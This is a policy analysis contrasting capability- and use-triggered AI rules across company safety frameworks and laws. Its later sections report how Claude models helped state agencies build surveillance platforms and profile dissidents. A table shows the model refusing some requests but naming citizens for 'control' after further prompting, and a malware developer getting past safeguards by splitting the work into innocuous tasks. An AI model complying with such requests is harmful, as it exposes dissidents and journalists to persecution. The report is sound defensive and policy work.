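# Capability-triggered and use-triggered rules for frontier AI models

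## Four things that can trigger a rule on AI

A capability-triggered rule requires the makers and users of AI to take extra precautions when a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice produce a pathogen. A use-triggered rule requires them when someone uses AI for a purpose lawmakers consider sensitive, such as police profiling or screening job applicants. The difference matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the same model can serve a hospital, an advertising agency and an army.

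Companies wrote the first capability rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in late 2023, and more than a dozen firms have done so since, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. These published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, specify which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The European Union then enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since approved statutes on frontier developers, which the Washington think tank CSIS compares in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

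A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply. Most triggers are numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. American banking law has long worked this way, with closer supervision for any bank that holds $250 billion or more in assets. In AI, the quantity can be a model's measured capability, the computing power used to train it, or the size of the company that built it. The fourth trigger is use, meaning who deploys the system and for what, and it is usually not expressed as a number.

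### How each trigger works

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability in one risk area at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Before release, the developer must test the model, compare the result with the threshold, and either add safeguards or hold the model back if it exceeds the threshold. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) asks whether a model would significantly help people without much scientific training acquire, make or use a biological weapon, "compared to other available resources". That last phrase refers to uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. A model that only repeats what any search engine would turn up gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

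This trigger depends on test results, which the developer usually produces. That is a weakness if a legislature wants to adopt it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for those properties.

Compute thresholds avoid that problem. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The developer must again act, but it can estimate the figure before training begins, and whoever runs the data centre can in principle check it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for example, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute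 stands in for capability. Regulating capability itself would be more direct, but as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment.

Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability over time. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside a California bill of that year, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type gain much of their ability from computation done while answering a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also debatable whether the count should include failed training runs or computation used to generate artificial training data. For such reasons, *Risk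 thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as an initial filter to identify models for closer inspection.

A rule can also depend on the developer's size. California's SB 53 of 2025 (text in the AGORA database of AI laws) places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead, with $1 billion a year on AI research and development as a sample threshold. Under a size-based rule, the duties fall on the company, the evidence of whether it is covered is in its accounts, and it can know this before it starts training its next model. These duties can cover conduct unrelated to any particular model, such as how the company vets staff or guards its algorithms.

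The California working group is wary of ordinary measures of company size. A rule based on size could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a very influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI if it went by head count. It might also cover a large, old firm in another industry that had only begun to experiment with AI.

These three triggers all concern the model or its maker. A use trigger depends on who deploys a system, for what purpose or on whom. The deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system, not the developer who made the model. The standard example is the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which spans eight areas, from biometrics to elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and whether a system is on it depends only on the system's intended purpose.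 Some entries are also limited to particular deployers. For example, the entry on criminal profiling covers systems for law enforcement authorities or those acting on their behalf. The entry on influencing elections applies to any deployer.

The European use rule applies before anyone has used the system. The provider, the Act's word for the company that puts a system on the market, must assess the system's intended purpose before selling it. The evidence is therefore what the provider specifies and advertises, and the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. There is reason to worry about this self-assessment. The California working group cites an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, as a warning that such rules can lead to "widespread null compliance".

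Other use rules apply during use. The most common is the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. To enforce it, the developer must act against the customer and needs evidence of who the customer is and what they are doing.

Whether anyone can get that evidence depends on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, where staff can monitor use and cut it off. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek-R1, can be downloaded and run by anyone without the developer's involvement, so the developer has no log of requests to inspect and no account to close. A use rule that relies on the developer's monitoring therefore works only on hosted models, while a capability test works equally well on both types because it happens before release.

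### The gap, stated formally

The two main kinds of rule have conditions that share no terms. Take a model *m* and a set of risk areas, such as biology and cyberattack. In each area *r* the developer's tests give the model a score *s*(*m*, *r*), and the framework sets a threshold *t*(*r*). The capability rule for that area fires when

*s*(*m*, *r*) ≥ *t*(*r*)

and it brings in safeguards against misuse in area *r*. Now let *d* be a deployer, *p* a purpose, and *L* the list of pairs that lawmakers or a developer have decided to control. The use rule fires when

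(*d*, *p*) ∈ *L*.

The first condition does not include *d* or *p*, and the second does not include *m*. Let *H* be the set of pairs that do harm. The gap for model *m* is the set of pairs in *H* that are not in *L* and that no safeguard required by a capability rule would hinder.

Rules triggered by compute or company size do little on their own to shrink the gap. Their conditions don't include *d* or *p* either, and the duties they impose tend to lead back to capability tests. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. European rules go somewhat further and add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related complaint that existing capability and compute thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve, but "little about who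 downstream may obtain that capability". The gap defined here is wider than this access problem because it also includes people who have every right to buy the model and then do harm with it.

A capability trigger can miss a harmful pair in two ways. The model may score below every threshold, so no capability safeguards apply. Or it may cross a threshold in an area unrelated to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum says that crossing a threshold signals the need for more rigorous risk assessment "for this domain", along with stronger baseline safety and security measures. A developer whose model crosses the biology threshold will install safeguards against biological misuse, but these won't stop an official from using the model to compile a list of dissidents. The stronger security helps in part, because it makes it harder to steal the model's files and use them for surveillance, but it doesn't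 prevent a paying customer from using the model for the same purpose.

The second way to escape a rule is easy to overlook. A model can exceed several capability thresholds, have extensive safeguards and published test results, and still be as available for surveillance as a much weaker model.

The gap is only in AI rules, so privacy statutes, police law or export controls may still apply to a pair that falls in it.

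### One task, three customers

Suppose a customer gives a model 10,000 social media posts and asks for a table showing each author's city and political leaning. A clerk spending half a minute on each post would need about 83 hours. The customer might be a market researcher comparing opinion across cities, a political campaign looking for persuadable voters, or a secret police force drawing up a list of people to watch. The posts, the instruction and the table can be identical in all three cases.

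A rule triggered by capability, training compute or developer revenue would treat all three customers the same. Guessing a writer's city and politics from a post takes only ordinary reading skill, so it adds nothing to a model's score in biology or cyberattack. The training compute was fixed long before any of the customers used the model, and the developer's revenue is the same in all three cases. Only the deployer and the purpose differ, so only a use-triggered rule could distinguish the customers.

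The European list separates them to some extent. For the police, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives a close match in its *Law Enforcement* examples. It lists as high-risk a system that monitors online posts, classifies users by sentiment, posting patterns and networks, and flags possible extremist affiliation. The high-risk label does not forbid such a system, but the system must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management.

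Under the European Commission's draft, the campaign's classification depends on how it uses the table. A system that uses the table to target political advertisements is high-risk. Using the table to schedule rallies or choose topics counts as campaign logistics, which is not high-risk because voters are not directly exposed to the output. The researcher's work also falls outside the high-risk list, as long as it only informs and does not seek to influence an election.

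These examples come from a consultation draft. The Commission states in the chapter on general principles that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Even if the court agreed with every example, many cases would remain uncovered. The classification governs systems sold or used in the Union, so a secret police force elsewhere can fall outside it. The police example also assumes a system built for police work. If the system is a general-purpose model, the provider's duties under the list depend on the purpose it declared, regardless of how an officer later uses the model. The developer of a hosted model could see the 10,000 posts, but could not tell from the request alone which of the three customers had sent it. It would also need account details, a contract, or other requests from the same customer.

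### Why developers chose capability triggers

Developers had sensible reasons for building their frameworks on capability. A developer can test a model before release, while it still has complete control over the model, but it cannot foresee every user. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that future models may make possible entirely new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which nobody could list in advance.

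Capability was also chosen because risk is hard to measure. The ideal trigger would be risk itself, expressed as the probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do with the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody has the data to do that for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability as a compromise, easier to measure than risk and more closely related to the actual danger than compute is.

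But the Forum's criteria for what belongs in a framework also explain why post-sorting is left out. Its technical report favours risks where the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it may be sudden or irreversible. Bioweapons fit these criteria well. A secret police force, however, already has clerks who can sort posts. The model mainly makes this work faster and cheaper rather than adding a new ability, and the harm builds up one file at a time. Cutting 83 hours of reading to a few minutes is probably a form of uplift for a police force with millions of posts to read, but a test of whether a novice can make a weapon will not detect it.

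The Forum partly concedes this, writing that capability thresholds used alone "may miss important contextual factors" about how people could use a system after deployment. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, reviews criticism of the company frameworks and records a recommendation that the frameworks take deployment contexts into account. To follow it, a developer would have to gather evidence about its customers as well as its models.

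## What company safety frameworks test for and what they leave out

The leading developers' published frameworks call for evidence about customers in only a few situations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current on a page updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

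| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Risk areas | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
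| Sample threshold | The model can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential | Misuse of the model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |
| Harm in scope | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", among others | Severe harm, with a lower tier for significant harm | Severe harm that is also novel and either immediate or irreversible |
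| Persuasion | No threshold | Has a threshold | Handled outside the framework |

"Misaligned" here describes an AI system that acts on aims its developers did not intend. None of the three companies has a risk area for surveillance.

The companies don't present these lists as complete. Anthropic writes that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns, and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices. Anthropic also declines to tie "catastrophic risk" to any statutory definition and deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate framework in May to cover California and EU requirements.

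Some omissions are surprising even for catastrophic risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. In a policy proposal on the obligations of large developers, Anthropic does include offensive cyber operations among four priority risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Surveillance is missing from that list too.

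### From threat model to safeguard

Google's framework bases each threshold on a threat model, a specific account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. Staff trace the main foreseeable paths to that harm and work out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. That set becomes the threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability.

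Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" based on the scenarios in its threat models. Testers try to give the model the kinds of tools and extra computing power that real users would add, since a model tested without them may look weaker than it will be in practice. Google also sets an alert threshold to warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

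If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google may then release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. Google also considers what rival models can do, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

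The frameworks include two kinds of safeguards. Security measures make it harder to steal or alter the model's files. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use, make the released model harder to misuse.

Google writes that a model that reaches no threshold "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That inference is reasonable for the scenarios Google has modelled, but it doesn't cover harms that need only ordinary capabilities, which matters for uses such as surveillance. Google's other practices may still restrict those uses, but the decision under the framework is to proceed.

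OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

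Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, so the threshold affected how the company ran its model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 framework, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Google similarly writes that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.

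### How firmly the thresholds bind

Anthropic's original policy was stricter on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause, less careful ones could set the pace.

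The company now relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, where it assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

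Mowshowitz, who reviewed the August 2026 report section by section, welcomes how much it discloses but doubts that the thresholds still work as advance commitments. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. Mowshowitz also thinks developers would probably act on an obvious danger even if no threshold had been crossed. If Mowshowitz is right, the published text is a weaker guide to what a company will do. A developer might also respond to a use that its framework does not mention, though nothing obliges it to.

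Safeguards can also be off when a company's policy would lead readers to expect them to be on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Biological weapons are the best-developed part of these frameworks, so a gap that long is a reason for some caution about relying on written commitments in less developed areas.

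Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories in the update that replaced this rule, while others, including Steven Adler, voiced concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about where the company set its thresholds, especially for cyber.

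### State surveillance against OpenAI's criteria

The same update introduced criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for areas that might cause severe harm but do not yet qualify. The list includes long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, but not surveillance.

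A security service could use a general-purpose model to read citizens' posts and messages and compile files on government critics. The threat is plausible, since Anthropic (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven areas in which it disrupted misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

The case fails most clearly on measurability. A score is useful as a trigger only if a higher score means more danger. Developers can easily measure how well a model translates a message or guesses its writer's politics, but those scores are only weakly related to danger. A market researcher needs at least as much accuracy as the security service. A less accurate model may even do more harm in police hands, because it will put more uninvolved people on the list.

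Most people would consider the harm severe if an AI system helped a government jail thousands of critics. But a definition of severity that counts only deaths and economic damage would leave out much of that harm, including lost jobs, short detentions and things people no longer dare to write.

Surveillance fails the novelty criterion if "novel" refers only to the kind of act, because secret police opened letters and kept card files long before computers. It has a good chance of passing if "novel" also covers scale and cost, because no government could previously have paid enough people to read nearly everyone's messages.

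Surveillance also fits poorly with the requirement of immediate or irreversible harm. Files accumulate over years, and a later government can delete them and release prisoners. But an execution is irreversible, and a government that uses surveillance to eliminate all organised opposition may be very hard to replace.

A capability must meet every one of OpenAI's criteria to get onto its list. One could argue that surveillance meets the criteria for severity, novelty and irreversibility, but it would still be left off, even with a lower bar for severity, because no test of the model closely tracks the harm.

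Anthropic's criteria are looser, and surveillance does better on them. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic gives priority to threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages, which are

*E* = Σ *pᵢDᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of a potential harm and *Dᵢ* is its size. Nothing in this sum requires the harm to be sudden. A harm that is nearly certain can outweigh a much larger one that is very unlikely. Anthropic also checks threats against history and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past. State surveillance has been neither.

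Two of Anthropic's other considerations count against including surveillance. First, the company considers whether AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions, and governments already have wiretaps, informers and databases. Second, it puts more emphasis on prevention when early warning is difficult, and the developer of a hosted model has some chance of noticing surveillance as it happens, although a customer can hide what the model is being used for.

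Anthropic says it keeps the list short because its attention is limited. It believes that concentrating on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it doesn't imply that the risks left out are small.

### Why two developers treated persuasion differently

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under its framework until April 2025, when it moved persuasion out. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It announced the move together with the new criteria, so it presumably judged that persuasion did not meet all five.

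Google did the opposite five months later, when its September 2025 framework introduced a critical level for "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a powerfully manipulative model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. A Google DeepMind representative said the company was tracking this capability and had developed new evaluations that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

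Google included manipulation because early research led it to count this among the areas where future models are most likely to pose severe risks. Its decision to build evaluations also suggests that it considers the risk measurable. Researchers can compare participants' beliefs before and after they talk to a model, and compare the model's effect with that of a human persuader or a leaflet. No similar experiment exists for surveillance, whose targets need not interact with the model.

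Google kept the manipulation threshold in its April 2026 revision. The revision added lower-tier levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for automated research and misalignment, but not for manipulation, though Google said it might add others later. A model with moderate persuasive ability therefore triggers nothing under the manipulation heading.

An influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, may not need an unusually persuasive model. An operator might want a thousand fake accounts to post passable comments in six languages. A test of how far one conversation shifts one person's beliefs would not measure how useful that volume is to the operator. OpenAI's limits on campaigning and its misuse investigations allow it to act against this operator even if the model is mediocre, but only if it finds out what the operator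 is doing. Google can apply its threshold without knowing about the customer, but the threshold covers only exceptional persuasive ability. The two approaches complement each other, and a developer could reasonably use both.

### Why ordinary skills escape the tests

Surveillance depends mostly on translating, summarising, classifying and writing routine software. If a developer followed Google's procedure to set a capability threshold for surveillance, the threat model would be easy to write, and the smallest sufficient set of capabilities would consist of those ordinary skills. Every current frontier model would cross the threshold, along with many weaker ones. The developer would then have to restrict translation and classification for all its customers or accept the risk and change nothing. Raising the threshold would spare innocent customers these restrictions, but it would also let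 a security service use the model for surveillance.

The usual way of measuring uplift adds to the difficulty. A simple version is

*U* = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success with other tools).

If a model's help raises a novice's chance of completing a step in making a weapon from 5% to 30%, the uplift, *U*, is 25 percentage points. *U* is close to zero for a police clerk sorting posts, who succeeds with or without the model.

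The formula measures whether one person succeeds at one task, not how many times an organisation can afford to repeat it. At half a minute per post, sorting 10 million posts a day would take more than 10,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts. Using a model removes most of that wage bill.

Developers can base thresholds on saved labour if they choose to. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

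A developer could write a similar threshold for surveillance, such as the point at which a model can replace most of an agency's analysts at competitive cost. But while Anthropic can observe its own researchers, it has no comparable view of a foreign security service. A model may already have passed that point for simple sorting. The threshold would then be a useful warning to the public, but the developer still couldn't use it to decide which customers to refuse.

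The harm a model can do also depends on its user's data and power. A stalker may have a few public posts to work from, while an interior ministry using the same model has phone, border and tax records and can arrest people. Google's testers can give a model better tools and more computing power, but they can't reproduce a population's records or a police force in a laboratory.

Anthropic considers states in its framework mainly as possible sources of catastrophe. For the automated research threshold, it recommends that developers show that no team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This recommendation would not cover a state that uses the model to watch its own citizens unless the result counted as catastrophic.

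Anthropic's misuse cases are consistent with the view that harmful uses often don't require the strongest model. The company's September 2026 report, which includes surveillance cases, found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose notable cases rather than a representative sample, and offenders may have had less access to the newer models. Still, a rule that applied only to Fable and Mythos-class models would not have covered any of the surveillance cases in the report.

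### Safeguards that depend on the user

The frameworks take some account of who the customer is. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include classifiers, which automatically block dangerous exchanges, but trusted users can get exemptions. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need answers that the company would withhold from the public. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed different safeguards for different settings. When the company introduced this change, it required models on general release to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, while sufficiently trusted users could have access under access controls and monitoring.

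Google's narrower allowance lets it skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk. A developer can similarly release a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted organisations that defend networks. Such programmes are a real use trigger, because the developer must find out who the customer is before granting access.

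In these programmes the customer's identity usually matters only after a capability has raised concern. In the notation used earlier, with *V* as the set of vetted customers, the full safeguards for risk area *r* apply when

*s*(*m*, *r*) ≥ *t*(*r*) and *d* ∉ *V*.

The rule now includes the deployer *d*, but nobody needs vetting if the model scores below the threshold. Cyber vetting is meant to establish whether an organisation will use hacking skills responsibly. A government agency that defends public networks could therefore pass and then use the same model to translate dissidents' messages, unless its terms of access forbade it.

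Anthropic goes further by heading its list "capability or usage threshold". Its entry on misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, conditions that depend on deployment as well as ability. Anthropic expects that this entry may eventually apply to AI inside governments. However, the danger it addresses is sabotage by the AI system itself. If a security agency depended on a model, a developer following this recommendation would have to argue that the model would not sabotage the agency's work in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely, but would not have to ask whether the work was harming anyone.

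The strictest controls on users in Anthropic's document apply to AI developers themselves. Anthropic recommends that once a model can automate research, its developer should have an internal usage policy and controls that limit even the chief executive's ability to get around it. This assumes that a capable model is dangerous in the hands of a powerful insider, even one with legitimate access, and the same reasoning could apply to a powerful customer.

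Anthropic could apply a use-triggered rule at an existing step in its procedures, when the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with that policy. But the policy concerns catastrophic risk, so a surveillance contract that posed no such risk could pass this review. Any objection would have to come from the usage policy or the contract's own terms.

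## State surveillance built with ordinary Claude models

Governments and their contractors already use general-purpose models for surveillance, including models whose developers forbid it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found and shut down between January and July 2026. The report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The operators worked for or with state bodies in Mali, China and Iran, or sold surveillance commercially. All used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos.

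Some operators had Claude write surveillance software, and others had it read people's posts and messages and compile files on them. Banning an operator's account stops the reading, at least until the operator finds another model, but software that Claude has already written keeps running.

### Software that outlasts the account

A single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic thinks this person was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators and covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic gives no figure for how many people the intelligence service has investigated with it.

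Claude did the work of an engineering team in building the platform. The platform can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match a person against the national biometric registry. It also writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component. He or she also set the system to keep data indefinitely.

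Deleting a check of this kind is trivial for a programmer, and no test of dangerous capabilities would detect it. Yet the deletion may have done more to expose Malians to abuse than any of the platform's harder engineering. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The ban did not affect the platform, because it runs on local computers and uses a local language model to write the dossiers. Claude helped write the software but did not analyse the dossiers, so even close monitoring of the account would not have revealed whom the service was watching.

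The Iranian cases involve both building tools and analysis. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit, in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a malicious Firefox extension. A member of the unit used it to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built tools to unmask users of messaging apps and match phone numbers to names.

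The other unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A clerk spending half a minute on each tweet would have needed about 1,300 hours, or 160 working days.

Both units fed data into a central case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman lists their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action". The bans ended both units' access to Claude, but the extension was already in use and Arman probably belongs to the government. Someone other than Anthropic, such as the browser's maker, would have to block the extension.

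### Reading posts and messages for the state

The commercial case closely resembles the earlier example of a customer sorting 10,000 posts. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes was run by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. At that rate, 10,000 posts would take about 400 requests.

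The platform sorted users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region into six groups, including clerical, military and youth. It then produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government documents. The user had also created more than 255 fake social media identities, apparently for later use.

This ban probably achieved more than the one in Mali. S2T's platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of its surveillance process on real targets. The platform also depended on Claude to sort posts, so S2T would have to replace Claude. That may not be difficult, since many other models can do the same task.

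Outside reporting gives the case some support. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. According to the investigation, S2T's services included infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices.

A Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria used Claude for more than sorting. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with separate software, then had Claude turn them into structured records in Chinese. Claude matched identities across platforms and profiled people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble, disillusionment or separation from their families. The operator specifically looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Only someone working with China's domestic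 security services could use those relatives as leverage.

The operator wanted to recruit people, in some cases for payment, who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the operator approached or whether anyone agreed to inform. Its ban ended the operator's use of Claude for translation and analysis, but the operator's collection software ran elsewhere and presumably kept working.

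Chinese police and state security bodies also used Claude for office work. A municipal cyber police unit used it to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau had it write daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau then turned its procedure into a manual, with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Staff would still have the manual after a ban, and could probably use much of it with another model.

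The savings in labour varied. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence operation that once needed many teams of analysts and now runs from a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. A contractor writing briefings for Chinese officials, however, processed only about 15 to 30 news articles a day. One or two people could read that many, so Claude was probably mainly a convenience.

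Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* also quotes him saying operators are "automating parts of the job". This fits the earlier point that the usual uplift tests miss labour savings.

### What Claude refused

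Claude turned down some of this work. The refusals mostly concerned requests whose purpose was obvious from the wording.

| Operator | Claude refused | Claude still provided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiles, recruitment scripts and live translation |
| User at a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest | After further prompting, guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control" |
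| Two Iranian security units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software they asked for |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same work, in smaller pieces |

"Control" in the police academy case included intercepting people on their way to file complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. In another Chinese case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

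The Iranian results suggest that misuse is harder for an AI developer to recognize in software requests than in requests to profile a named dissident, where the purpose is clear. Ordinary programmers ask every day for help fixing a browser extension or designing a web page for a database, so these requests usually don't reveal a harmful purpose. The malware developer exploited this by breaking projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Safeguards are therefore weakest against help with building software, which a later ban cannot undo.

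A developer could look for patterns across an account's whole history, and Anthropic says it has added the patterns from these cases to its detection systems. This should make it harder for the same operators to return, but it may not catch a new consultant building a different platform.

### Surveillance cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar cases since February 2025, although the users in those cases mostly wanted help with designs and paperwork. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. According to the sales material, the tool looked for calls to join human rights protests abroad and sent its findings to Chinese authorities.

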